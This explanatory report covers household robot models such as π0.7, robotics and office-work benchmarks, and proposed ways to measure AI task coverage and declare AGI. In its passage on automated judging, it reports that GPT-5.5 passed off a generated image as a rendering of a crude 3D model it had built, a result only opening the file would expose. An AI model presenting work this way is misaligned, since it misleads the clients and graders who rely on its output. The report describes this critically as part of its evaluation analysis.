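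Soft objects are difficult for robots because they have no fixed shape. A crumpled shirt looks different every time, and the robot has to find the collar and sleeves before it can fold it. Glass is difficult for depth cameras, which measure distance by the light that comes back from a surface. Much of the light passes through a drinking glass, so the camera may measure the distance to the table behind it instead.

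Chores also involve more steps than they seem to. Doing the laundry means emptying pockets, treating stains, sorting, washing, drying, folding and putting the clothes away. Crowe (2025) wrote in *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X's NEO humanoid* that nobody had shown a robot doing all seven. Robotics companies often film their robots folding, but that is only one of the steps. People may also interrupt the work, as when a toddler takes a towel the robot has just put down.

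### How a robot foundation model works

The American startup Physical Intelligence introduced a robot foundation model called π0.7 in April 2026. It has about five billion parameters, the numbers a neural network learns in training. Four billion are in a version of Gemma 3, a model that Google had already trained on text and images. Another 860 million are in an "action expert", a smaller network that produces the robot's movements.

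Suppose someone asks the robot to clean the kitchen. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe roughly these steps:

1. A planning model turns the request into a short instruction, such as "open the fridge door".
2. An image generator can then draw what the robot's cameras should see once the step is going well, perhaps with a gripper around the handle. The picture shows where to hold the door, which the words leave out.
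3. The large model takes in the instruction, the picture, the positions of the robot's joints and the views from up to four cameras. It also sees a few earlier frames, one second apart, so it has some memory of what just happened.
4. The action expert starts with random numbers and refines them in five passes into 50 small movement commands. On most of the company's robots these cover one second.
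5. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands, and then the model looks again and produces new ones.

On most of these robots, the model processes new camera images at least twice a second, so it can react when a shirt slips or a door swings back.

The model learns mainly by imitation. Each recording pairs what the robot saw, *o*, with the movements that followed, *a*, and a context, *C*, which includes the instruction. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded movements as probable as possible, given what the robot saw and the context, by maximizing the average of log π(*a* | *o*, *C*).

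A model trained by plain imitation copies bad recordings as faithfully as good ones, so developers have often thrown the bad ones away. Physical Intelligence keeps them and labels them with the length of the attempt, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot was making a mistake at that moment. When the robot is working, its prompt specifies quality 5, no mistakes and a brisk pace. The model can therefore learn what a clumsy attempt looks like without repeating it.

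To test the labels, Ai and colleagues trained eight models on recordings of people teleoperating robots to fold laundry. The training sets ranged from the best 30 per cent of the recordings to all of them. Adding worse recordings could harm models trained without labels, but models trained with labels kept improving. This is useful because robot data is scarce and robots produce failed attempts without extra effort.

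### How well did π0.7 do?

Physical Intelligence tested π0.7 on its own robots and scored the results itself. On tasks in the training data, it compared π0.7 with specialists, versions of an earlier model that had each practised one job by trial and error. The single general model roughly matched the specialists at making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes. It completed more items per hour than they did when assembling boxes and folding button-up shirts, the hardest type of laundry. On familiar tasks it often succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time.

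The comparison shows that one model can perform many tasks to a high standard, but it's a little less impressive than it sounds, because π0.7's training data included recordings of the specialists at work. π0.7 did worse when the researchers left such recordings out, so the comparison doesn't show that developers can skip training specialists.

**Folding a shirt on an unfamiliar robot.** The company had collected its folding data mostly on small, light arms. It then used π0.7 to control two large industrial arms, for which it had no folding data. The robot folded a T-shirt laid flat on a table 80 per cent of the time. It gripped the cloth from straight above, whereas operators of the smaller robot had often tilted the gripper.

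For comparison, ten of the company's most experienced teleoperators tried the same job on the same arms. They averaged 375 hours of practice on various robots but had never folded a shirt with this one. Each made three attempts without a warm-up, and together they succeeded 80.6 per cent of the time. (Thirty attempts can't produce exactly that figure, but the discrepancy is too small to matter.) They scored 90.9 per cent on partial progress, slightly above the robot's 85.6. With so few attempts, luck alone could shift the human success rate by about 14 points in either direction.

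So the software controlled these arms about as well as a skilled operator using them for this job for the first time. Both folded much worse than a person does with bare hands. This suggests that a good part of the remaining gap comes from the arms and the controls, although the operators would presumably have improved with practice.

In the most discussed test, the robot had to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π0.7* (2026), reports that when given only that request, the robot made a few false starts and completed only part of the job. It did much better when a person talked it through the job one step at a time. The researchers then trained the planning model on these coaching sessions, and afterwards the robot did about as well without a coach. Nobody had to guide its arms at any stage.

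The exact wording mattered a great deal. An early version of the experiment succeeded 5 per cent of the time, according to one of the researchers, quoted by BusinessGhana. About half an hour spent improving the explanation raised that to 95 per cent. The robot could evidently already make the movements it needed, but lacked a good explanation of which to make next. This is encouraging, but a family would not want to spend half an hour rewording instructions before each new chore.

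It is hard to say how new the task was. Physical Intelligence searched its training data and found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, plus some from DROID, a public collection of robot data. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* notes that in the DROID footage an arm opens an air fryer drawer and puts a bottle inside, which is very close to loading a potato. Ai and colleagues concede that in such a large dataset they can't always tell which tasks are new. Whether the robot worked the task out or partly remembered it matters for forecasting, because a robot that mostly remembers will do badly at chores nobody has recorded.

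**Unfamiliar homes.** In April 2025, Physical Intelligence introduced an earlier model, π0.5, promising "open-world generalization", meaning that it should work in places it had not seen. The company compared it with π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were absent from the training data. In 14 scenarios, the robot received three to six instructions in a row, such as tidying objects or wiping up a spill. π0.7 followed clearly more of them than π0.5. But the score counts individual instructions, and a person had already divided the work into steps. Ai and colleagues say that simply asking the robot to do a long chore that is new to it would not work.

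Overall, they put success at 60 to 80 per cent when either the task or the combination of task and robot is new.

### The Robot Olympics

A company that chooses its own tasks can choose ones its robot is good at. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson offered an alternative, a "Humanoid Olympic Games" of everyday tasks that he demonstrated himself. IEEE Spectrum published his list, which has five events: doors, laundry, tools, fingertip work and wet work. Each event has a bronze, a silver and a gold task. Holson thought at the time that home robots were 15 years away, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*.

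Three months later, Physical Intelligence claimed gold in three events and silver in the other two. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes a robot completing three gold-medal tasks: going through a self-closing door, using a key and washing a greasy pan. The robot also turned a sock inside out and picked up pretend dog mess with a bag. The model was a version of π0.6, the predecessor of π0.7, and the company trained it further for each task, usually on less than nine hours of new recordings.

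On average, the robot succeeded at its tasks 52 per cent of the time and got 72 per cent of the way through them. The company also gave the same extra training to a vision-language model with no earlier training on robot data, which never succeeded and got 9 per cent of the way through on average. General experience with robots therefore made a large difference, but the robot still needed hours of recordings to learn what most people could do after watching once.

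Hardware ruled out the two remaining gold tasks. The gripper was too wide to fit inside a dress shirt's sleeve, and it could peel an orange only with a metal tool, which broke the rules.

These results are better evidence than an ordinary company demonstration because Holson set the tasks. But the company ran and judged the trials itself, and it changed some of the conditions. For example, it used a fixed robot for some tasks that Holson had intended for a mobile one.

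### What do outside tests find?

The best shared test of household robots is BEHAVIOR, which a Stanford-based group organises. The 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge set 100 complete chores in seven simulated homes, including making microwave popcorn, composting waste and installing smoke detectors. Competitors received 20,000 recordings of people doing the chores by teleoperation, about 200 per chore, totalling 1,950 hours. The test therefore measures how reliably software can do chores it was trained on when the objects are in new positions, but not whether it can do new chores.

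Entrants run their own software on a public set of arrangements, and the organisers then rerun the leading entries on hidden ones. The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) rules allow one run per arrangement and forbid teams from combining their best attempts into a result. Teams compete on a score that gives partial credit. If a chore requires four cups in a cupboard and the robot puts away three, it earns 0.75, but the chore does not count as complete.

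The winner of the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, which had 50 chores, completed 12.4 per cent of its hidden runs, according to the *Challenge Leaderboard*. The 2026 runner-up completed 41.2 per cent, its developers report in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026). Another 2026 entry completed 454 of 1,000 runs in its developers' own trials, according to *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026).

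| Entry | Chores | Who ran the test | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner, 2025 | 50 | Organisers, hidden arrangements | 12.4% |
| Runner-up, 2026 | 100 | Organisers, hidden arrangements | 41.2% |
| *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence*, 2026 | 100 | Its own team, public arrangements | 45.4% |
| *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, ninth place, 2026 | 100 | Its own team, public arrangements | 27.3% |

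Completing more than three times as many runs in a year is fast progress, though the two contests used different chores and rules. The ninth-placed team offers a cleaner comparison. On the 50 chores from 2025, the partial-credit score of its robot model rose from 0.260, about what won that year, to 0.371. (Its overall result also includes some runs in which a language model called Astra took over hard tasks.)

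Average scores don't show how much performance varies between chores. The same team's robot model scored at least 0.75 on 13 chores and zero on eight. People had completed the chores by teleoperation in the same simulator, so the low scores mostly reflect poor control rather than poor hardware.

BEHAVIOR also provides an outside check on π0.5. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026), by the developers of a rival system, reports training both systems on the contest's data and testing them on five of the chores. π0.5 completed 7 of 100 runs and the rival system completed 37. The developers had a reason to want their own system to win, and the result applies to their version of π0.5, not to π0.7. Even so, it shows how much worse a well-known model can do when somebody else chooses the chores.

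The simulation makes some things easier than in real life. It allows the software a second of running time for each tiny step of movement, which adds up to nearly 11 hours for the longest chore, so a high score doesn't show that a robot could work at a useful speed. Simulators also handle contact, friction and cloth poorly, which affects this contest as much as it affects training.

### How errors add up over a long chore

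If a chore has *n* steps and the robot gets each one right with probability *p*, it completes the chore with probability *pⁿ*. This assumes that the steps fail independently and that one failure ruins the chore.

| Success per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

Raising a robot's success rate on each step from 95 to 99 per cent more than doubles the number of 20-step chores it completes. Even 99.9 per cent may not satisfy an owner, because a robot that did ten such chores a day would still fail at one about every five days.

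The same calculation applies to the stages of a chore. If a robot completed each of the seven stages of laundry 90 per cent of the time, roughly π0.7's success rate on familiar tasks, it would finish 48 per cent of loads. At 80 per cent per stage, the upper end of π0.7's range for new tasks, it would finish 21 per cent.

A robot can do better than this if it notices its mistakes. If it gets each step right 95 per cent of the time and can always retry once after a failure, its success rate per step rises to 99.75 per cent, and it completes 95 per cent of 20-step chores instead of 36 per cent. Learning to recover can therefore help as much as learning to be precise, and the gallbladder robot relied heavily on recovery. But some failures, such as dropping a wine glass, can't be undone. If that is true of one failure in five, the robot completes only 79 per cent of chores.

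Real steps also differ in difficulty. The Robot Learning Collective, which won in 2025, found that its software had almost solved some chores, except from particularly awkward starting positions, but failed all ten attempts at others. If 19 steps of a chore are easy and the twentieth works half the time, the robot finishes the chore half the time, and improving the other 19 steps won't help.

### Why do demonstration videos look so much better?

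Developers can film a robot completing a chore even if it succeeds only once in many attempts. In the trials that *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* reports, the software failed more than half its runs but completed 88 of the 100 chores at least once, so its developers could have filmed a success at each of those 88. When the runner-up's team counted only the best run for each arrangement, its success rate came to 79.5 per cent, almost twice its official result.

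Editing can also hide the hard parts. Crowe describes most humanoid demonstrations as polished, scripted and limited snippets. A clip that starts with a clean shirt flat on a table leaves out finding it in the basket. The clip may not show that someone steered the robot, coached it or spent half an hour wording the request. Viewers also can't tell from the film whether the robot has practised in a kitchen for weeks or has just entered it.

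A genuine video is still useful because it shows that a robot's body and software can do a task, such as turning a sock inside out, at least once. To judge reliability, a viewer needs to know how many attempts the robot made and how many failed, preferably in a home that someone outside the company chose.

### What can a family buy?

Household robots that work without help do one job each. A leading robot vacuum costs about $1,400, and a new one from the drone maker DJI costs up to about $2,000 (DroneXL, 2025). Both clean floors on their own.

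NEO, from the Californian company 1X, is the best-known attempt at a more general household robot. It costs $20,000, or $499 a month. It is about as tall as an adult, moves slowly and runs for four hours on a charge (Merritt, 2026, *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*). According to OODA Loop's *1X NEO*, the company planned its first deliveries to American homes by the end of 2026, so no one yet has a long record of how well it works there.

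1X promises early owners of its NEO robot only "basic autonomy." Its product page, *NEO*, gives answering the door as an example of what the robot does by itself, and laundry as an example of a task for "Expert Mode." In that mode, an employee supervises the robot remotely at a scheduled time, and the session also helps the robot learn. eWeek's *1X's $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026* reports that teleoperators will partly control the first robots. According to TechRadar's *You can pre-order this charming Neo Home Robot today*, NEO can't cook yet, and its hands are waterproof but the rest of its body must stay dry.

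When an operator does laundry through NEO, the work counts as the operator's, not the robot's. If an operator cost 20 dollars an hour, 25 hours of help, less than an hour a day, would use up the whole monthly fee. To make money from chores, 1X will need robots that require human help as rarely as Waymo's cars do, so its business depends on the software improving. Remote operation gives 1X recordings from real homes, which are scarce, but it also means owners let a stranger look around the house through the robot's cameras.

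### Could it hurt someone?

1X has made NEO soft, slow and light. At just under 66 pounds (30 kilograms), it would do less damage in a fall than a heavier humanoid, although 30 kilograms landing on a toddler is still dangerous. Its padding also doesn't protect anyone from what it is carrying. A robot that cooks will handle knives, hot oil and boiling water near people who don't expect it to make mistakes. Physical Intelligence kept the knife on a lanyard when it had π0.7 slice a zucchini.

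Success rates are a poor measure of safety. A BEHAVIOR score depends on whether the robot meets the chore's goals, so a robot could put away every plate, knock a vase off the shelf and still get a full score. The π0.7 trials scored a few tasks partly on avoiding damage or bumps, but they did not measure injuries to people.

Measuring how often robots injure people would take a large fleet. RAND's reasoning about cars implies that it would take about 300,000 hours without an injury to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a robot injures someone less than once in 100,000 hours. One robot working four hours a day would need 205 years. A thousand robots would need about 75 days, as long as their owners reported every injury.

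## How would one judge what share of human tasks a system covers?

A system's coverage is the share of tasks on a stated list of human tasks that it does to a stated standard. The figure can change greatly with the list and the standard. In 2026 tests of computer work, the best AI systems scored 74 per cent on one sample of tasks and 16 per cent on another. Tests of physical work are much less developed.

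### Six choices behind one percentage

Before anyone can calculate coverage, someone has to decide:

- which tasks are on the list, and whether they include unpaid ones such as washing up
- how much each task counts, whether equally or in proportion to hours or wages
- whether the system must match a typical worker, a skilled one or the best in the field
- how often it must succeed
- how much it may spend
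- how much help people may give it.

Suppose a list has ten equally weighted tasks, six symbolic and four physical. A system succeeds at least half the time at five of the symbolic tasks and one of the physical ones. It succeeds at least 99 per cent of the time at only three tasks, all symbolic.

| Tasks counted | Coverage at 50% reliability | Coverage at 99% reliability |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 60% | 30% |
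| The six symbolic tasks | 83% | 50% |
| The four physical tasks | 25% | 0% |

The developer of this system could truthfully claim 83 per cent coverage, and a critic could truthfully reply that it covers 30.

Suppose task *i* has weight *wᵢ*, the weights add up to 1, and the system succeeds at the task with probability *pᵢ*. Its coverage at reliability *r* is the sum of *wᵢ* over all tasks for which *pᵢ* ≥ *r*. The weights need not be equal. Estimates of the symbolic share of US work run from 34 per cent of tasks to 65 per cent of hours. At the lower reliability, the system would cover 63 per cent of the total if the six symbolic tasks together had 65 per cent of the weight, and 45 per cent if they had 34 per cent.

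Most published scores give the share of tasks at which a system succeeded in a single attempt, which is an average of its success rates rather than coverage in this sense. Suppose the system in the example succeeds 99 per cent of the time at its three best tasks, 60 per cent at the next three and 10 per cent at the last four. It would pass about 52 per cent of single attempts. Another system that succeeded 52 per cent of the time at every task would get the same score, but its coverage at 99 per cent reliability would be zero.

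### Levels of performance and breadth

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) grades systems on how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can do. The lowest level for AI, "emerging", is about as good as an unskilled person. Higher levels compare the system with adults who have the relevant skill, so its written English is compared only with that of fluent, literate adults. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "expert" the 90th, "exceptional" the 99th, and "superhuman" better than everyone.

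Keeping the two scales separate prevents a system with one exceptional skill from being counted as general. The chess computer Deep Blue, for example, was exceptional but narrow. In September 2023 the paper rated ChatGPT and its rivals as "emerging AGI" because they were competent at writing short essays and simple programs but not at most other cognitive tasks.

The scheme specifies which humans to compare a system with, but has no task list or pass mark. Morris and colleagues leave open whether some tasks, such as learning a new skill, should be compulsory. They define the levels by performance on "most" tasks, but expect the eventual pass mark to be very high, though probably below 100 per cent. The system in the example succeeds at least half the time on 83 per cent of symbolic tasks, so it might pass if "most" meant a bare majority but would fail if it meant 90 per cent.

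A percentile for quality also leaves out reliability. Suppose an AI lawyer's typical brief is better than 90 per cent of lawyers' briefs, but one in twenty of its briefs cites a precedent it invented. The system would count as expert by the usual comparison, but no firm could let it file anything unchecked.

Another undecided question is whether the humans in the comparison may use tools. Morris and colleagues suggest comparing a self-driving car with a driver who has modern safety systems, since that is the realistic alternative. The insurance study of Waymo's cars made roughly this comparison when it looked at recent models separately. The same principle is awkward for office work, because if accountants normally work with an AI assistant, the AI has to beat an accountant who is using it, which is much harder than beating an accountant alone. A test of partial AGI should probably allow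 people the ordinary software of their trade but not the system being tested.

Testers can show that a system falls short of a level just by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. Showing that it has reached the level is harder, so Morris and colleagues want a "living" benchmark to which testers keep adding tasks. They argue that any failures still undiscovered after enough searching would be too unusual to matter in practice.

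### Ten abilities and their average

Hendrycks and colleagues test abilities instead of tasks. They adapt the tests that psychologists use on people, such as retelling a story after a delay, and award up to ten points for each of ten abilities. The total is an "AGI score" out of 100. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57.

| Ability | GPT-4, out of 10 | GPT-5, out of 10 | Alternative weight |
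|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 13% |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 12% |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 13% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 | 14% |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 12% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 | 7% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 | 7% |
| Vision | 0 | 4 | 8% |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 | 8% |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 6% |

The alternative weights come from *From Checklists to Clusters*, which objects to giving every ability the same 10 per cent. Under equal weights, a system that scored 90 per cent on speed and zero on storing memories would earn nine points for its speed, even though a system can learn over time if it is slow but not if it retains nothing. The paper proposes weights that depend partly on how closely each ability correlates with general intelligence in people.

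The paper's illustrative weights, applied to the published results, raise GPT-4's score from 27 to 30 and GPT-5's from 57 to 64. They don't solve the problem that the paper begins with, because they lower the weight of storing memories from 10 to 7 per cent, so a system with no long-term memory could score 93 instead of 90. A minimum mark for each ability would deal with that problem more directly. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a score of 90 could hide a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the ten results along with the total.

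Averaging is less misleading near the top of the scale. A system that scores above 95 has lost fewer than five points, so it must have at least half marks in every ability. Adam Khoja, who helped write the definition, uses that threshold in Khoja and Hiscott (2025), *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, where he gives a 50 per cent chance that a company will publicly release such a model by the end of 2028, and 80 per cent by the end of 2030. He and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to fix most of the gaps. The exception is long-term memory, which they think needs a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models of 2024.

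*From Checklists to Clusters* also objects to testing a system only once. A model might do well on a set of problems and much worse a day later, when it no longer has the earlier conversation. The paper proposes repeating the tests after a delay, without the old context, and measuring separately whether the system keeps its pattern of strengths, remembers what it learned, and corrects its own mistakes.

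The answer depends largely on whether the aim is to measure a system's abilities or the work it can do. Current models partly make up for poor memory by taking in very long documents and searching databases. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "contortions" because they hide a missing ability. But a client doesn't care whether her lawyer remembered a case or looked it up, so a measure of task coverage should allow notes and databases. The missing ability would still show up in long jobs. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the workarounds fail once a task requires days or weeks of accumulated experience.

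Even a perfect score would not establish partial AGI, because the score compares a system with a well-educated adult, who usually can't draft a merger agreement or design a bridge. Hendrycks and colleagues also say their score does not directly predict automation. In August 2026 the project's page still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so it is a poor guide to current systems.

### Samples of paid work

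One can measure coverage more directly by giving AI systems real work and asking professionals to judge the results. The best-known benchmarks of this kind are OpenAI's GDPval and the Remote Labor Index from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares their methods.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, from 44 occupations | 240 freelance projects |
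| Source | Experts wrote them | Freelancers had already done them for clients |
| Typical product | Reports, spreadsheets, emails | 3D models, video, graphic design, audio |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| The AI passes if | Experts prefer its work or call it a tie | Judges find it at least as good as the professional's |
| Best score | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026) | 15.8% (Fable 5, mid-2026) |

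Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen quickly. The best system scored 2.5 per cent at the benchmark's release, and less than eight months later Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1 per cent, a difference of less than one project. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra may well do better.

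Some of the rise comes from better working conditions. In the first tests, each model had an hour and little relevant software. Fable 5 had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI that criticised its drafts. But Brand and Burnham report that an earlier model, Opus 4.5, scored only 4 per cent after the testers had extended the time limit and installed more software. Better models therefore probably account for a good part of the rise.

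A system can match a professional on either benchmark without scoring 100 per cent. If a second freelancer, exactly as good as the first, did the same projects, each would win equally often, so the second would win or tie at least half the time. Human parity on the Remote Labor Index is therefore a score of about 50 per cent or a little more, and Fable 5 is less than a third of the way there. On GDPval, GPT-5.2 Pro tied 14 per cent of the time, and an equal rival with that many ties would score 57 per cent. The model won 60 per cent of the comparisons and lost 26 per cent, for a score of 74 per cent, so it was already doing better than the experts on these particular tasks.

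That result is much narrower than it sounds. Both benchmarks supply all the necessary information in advance, leave out the surrounding business, and allow no conversation with the client. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that its benchmark covers 23 of the 64 kinds of work on the freelance site Upwork and excludes projects that involve physical labour or dealing directly with clients. Brand and Burnham conclude that even very high scores would not show that AI could do whole jobs. They expect the effect to resemble that in programming, where people spend less time producing work and more time delegating and checking it.

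A third benchmark, APEX-Agents, mixes the relevant files with unrelated ones, as they might be in a real office. It covers banking, consulting and corporate law, and the best score in February 2026 was 30 per cent. The unrelated files may partly explain the low score, but the benchmark's developers also deliberately made the tasks hard for AI.

The cost of each successful project also matters. The Center for AI Safety let most models spend up to $50 per project and let Fable 5 spend up to $150. Fable 5 failed more than five times for every success, so if it had always spent the full $150, each acceptable project would have cost about $950. The original clients paid an average of $633. Many runs probably cost less than the limit, which would lower the $950 figure, but someone would also have to check the results to find the roughly one in six that was acceptable. Scale Labs reports savings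 separately from the share of projects completed, and counts a failed project as saving nothing.

Human judges are expensive, but replacing them with AI inflates the scores. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it agreed with people about older models. When it graded two newer models, it passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8 per cent of Opus 4.8's, while human judges had passed 6.3 and 8.3 per cent. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. In one project that could mislead a judge, a client asked for pictures of a redesigned bathroom, rendered from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 built a crude model and used an image generator to produce an attractive picture that didn't come from it. A judge could detect this only by opening the 3D file.

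### What would a manager accept?

Mertens and colleagues have covered far more kinds of work, though in less depth. They screened O\*NET's list for tasks with enough text and kept 63 per cent. GPT-5 then wrote short, self-contained examples of each task. The researchers collected answers of up to 700 words from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. People with experience in each occupation scored the answers from 1 to 9 without knowing that AI had written them. The results so far cover 6,648 tasks and about 60,000 ratings.

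A score of 7 means that a manager would accept the answer without changes, 8 that it matches an average worker's, and 9 that it is better. Across all the models, 60 per cent of answers reached 7, 50 per cent reached 8 and 27 per cent reached 9. The choice of human standard alone can therefore cut the share of answers that pass by more than half.

On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models' success rate at the lowest acceptable standard rose steadily from about 60 per cent in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. Mertens and colleagues project that if this trend continues, the rate will reach 88 to 97 per cent on most of these tasks by 2030, and 78 to 91 per cent at the standard of beating an average worker. They consider this a fast scenario because developers may not be able to keep increasing computing power at the same rate.

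A score of 97 per cent in 2030 would not mean that models could do 97 per cent of human work, or even of symbolic work. The screening removed more than a third of O\*NET's tasks, including the purely physical ones. Many of the remaining tasks are only partly textual, and the examples left out anything that requires opening files, using software or talking to people over several days. A manager might also accept an answer that later turns out to be wrong. These limitations are probably a large part of why models score so much higher here than on the Remote Labor Index.

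The results are also much weaker when higher reliability is required. In 2024 the best models succeeded 60 per cent of the time on tasks that take a person an hour and a half. But throughout the study period, the longest tasks on which they succeeded 80 per cent of the time took a person no more than about five minutes.

So current systems can do most short written tasks acceptably and can often produce better office documents than a professional, but they fail at most large projects that involve design, sound or 3D models. None of these tests repeats a task often enough to establish 99 per cent reliability. Judging by the 80 per cent result, few symbolic tasks met that standard in 2025, and newer models would have to be far more reliable for this to have changed.

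### Does coverage rise smoothly or in jumps?

Mertens and colleagues contrast "crashing waves" with "rising tides". In a crashing wave, AI quickly goes from nearly always failing at a group of tasks to nearly always succeeding. In a rising tide, it improves gradually at almost everything. Workers would have several years' warning of a rising tide but very little of a crashing wave.

One way to tell them apart is to see how fast success falls as tasks get longer. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. In METR's 2025 data, mostly on software and research tasks, success falls steeply with length. A model that succeeded at half of one-hour tasks would succeed at about 25 per cent of ten-hour tasks. On the shallower slope that Mertens and colleagues found, it would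 succeed at 43 per cent. The slopes were still shallow when they looked at each model separately, and errors in the estimated task lengths would have to be implausibly large to explain the difference.

The most likely explanation is the kind of work. A program with one serious bug may not run at all, so each extra step adds another chance to fail, whereas a long report with one weak paragraph is still usable. On the Remote Labor Index, success does not fall as tasks get longer. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they still can't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. Time horizons are therefore useful for programming but a poor measure of coverage across all symbolic work.

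A shallow slope also makes horizons appear to grow extremely fast. On the curve that Mertens and colleagues fitted, raising success from 60 to 70 per cent multiplies the length of task that a model can do at a fixed success rate by about 40. They therefore find that this length doubles every 2.7 months, even though the success rate rises by only 8 to 10 percentage points a year. They prefer to measure progress by the success rate, which is much easier to interpret.

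METR extended its comparison to other fields in 2025, including self-driving. According to Mertens and colleagues, METR did not report how steeply success falls in each field, so the comparison can't show whether those fields follow the wave or the tide.

Driving also shows how misleading a 50 per cent horizon can be. Suppose a car needs rescuing on average once every 100 hours, at random moments. An owner who drove an hour a day would be stranded three or four times a year. The chance of driving *t* hours without a rescue is e^(−*t*/100), so the car can drive only one hour with 99 per cent reliability. But its 50 per cent horizon is 69 hours, longer than any person drives without stopping, which makes the car seem to have passed human level.

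Gradual improvement can produce a sudden rise in coverage. In the study by Mertens and colleagues, the best models' average success fell from 67 per cent on tasks of about six minutes to 44 per cent on tasks of about five days. If the odds of success keep growing as they did in 2024 and 2025, the longest tasks will reach any given success rate only two to three years after the shortest. Coverage at 90 per cent reliability could then stay near zero for a long time before rising to almost all tasks within about three years. In practice it would probably rise more slowly, because this calculation ignores differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length.

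Coverage is even more likely to jump in physical work where mistakes are dangerous. A car that still needs a person behind the wheel saves no driver's labour, however much it improves. Once it is safe enough to drive alone, it can take over all the driving within its limits. Waymo's service began this way and then spread from city to city. A robot that puts away toys can start work much earlier because dropping one does little harm, so its coverage may rise more gradually.

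### A fair test of physical work

Outsiders can already judge coverage reasonably well in only one of the three physical fields, driving. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that robots struggle in unstructured environments but calls self-driving cars an exception, with promising early safety records. Household and surgical robots have no data comparable to Waymo's crash data, so someone would have to design a test to judge their coverage.

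The test should take place somewhere the robot has never been. For housework, the organisers could recruit a few hundred ordinary homes and keep the addresses secret until the day of the test. They should also keep some of the chores secret, which BEHAVIOR does not do.

People who don't work for the developer should run the trials and publish all of them, including any in which the robot stopped at the front door. They should record damage as well as success, and count a trial as a failure if the robot loads the dishwasher but breaks two glasses.

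*Defining AI Agents* describes a measure that combines success with efficiency. Researchers place a system in an unfamiliar environment and ask it to reach a goal. It scores zero if it fails and ℓ / max(*p*, ℓ) if it succeeds, where ℓ is the length of the shortest path and *p* is the length of the path it took. A system that goes twice as far as necessary therefore scores half a point. Testers of household robots could use time instead of distance, so a robot that took an hour to do a ten-minute chore would score one sixth.

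The organisers also need to count every kind of human help, including teleoperation, remote advice, resets, rewritten instructions and picking up dropped objects. The fairest single figure is minutes of human help per hour of robot work.

Having people do the same chores would make the results much easier to interpret. In each home, a practised operator would do them by controlling the robot, to help separate bad control from bad hardware, and an experienced cleaner would do them by hand. If the cleaner fails, the chore was unreasonable or the instructions were bad.

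The greatest obstacle is the number of trials. Five successes in a row are enough to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a robot succeeds at least half the time. Showing 90 per cent reliability takes 29 successes in a row, and showing 99 per cent takes 299. For a list of 100 chores, the 99 per cent standard would require 29,900 trials without a failure, and somebody would have to set up the chore again for each one. The same number of attempts at a programming task might take a few hours on enough computers. Organisers could reduce the number of trials by testing for 99 per cent reliability only where failure is dangerous, and by pooling similar chores.

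A surgical robot would have to be tested in stages, because no one can send an unproven one into 299 operating theatres. It would work first on tissue outside the body, then on animals, and then on patients with a surgeon ready to take over. Each takeover would count as a failure, even if the patient recovered fully.

### When to declare partial and full AGI

"All symbolic tasks" is a strict standard, and no finite test can prove that a system meets it. A workable rule for declaring partial AGI might be:

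1. People outside the developer publish the list of symbolic tasks, the weights and the pass marks in advance, but keep the test cases secret. The list includes unpaid work and projects lasting months.
2. Skilled workers do the same tasks with the ordinary tools of their trade.
3. The system passes a task if it succeeds at least as often as those workers, with no more help than they get and at no more than the cost of their time.
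4. It passes tasks that make up at least 95 per cent of the total weight, and at least 80 per cent within every major group, such as law, design or teaching.
5. Outsiders then spend several months looking for ordinary symbolic tasks that it can't do, and find no important group of them.

The third condition compares the system with people instead of requiring a 99 per cent success rate, because even skilled people fall short of that at some tasks. A forecaster or a salesman may fail more often than not. The cost limit matters because a system with unlimited money could make a thousand attempts and submit the best. The group minimum in the fourth condition stops excellent programming from compensating for an inability to teach. The figures of 95 and 80 are judgements, and a reasonable person could choose others.

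To count as full AGI, the system would have to pass the symbolic test and then a separate test of physical and mixed tasks, using existing robot bodies in places it had never been. Separate scoring matters because strong symbolic results could hide weak physical ones in a combined average. The rule should also require one system to pass both tests, so that a collection of specialised machines doesn't qualify.

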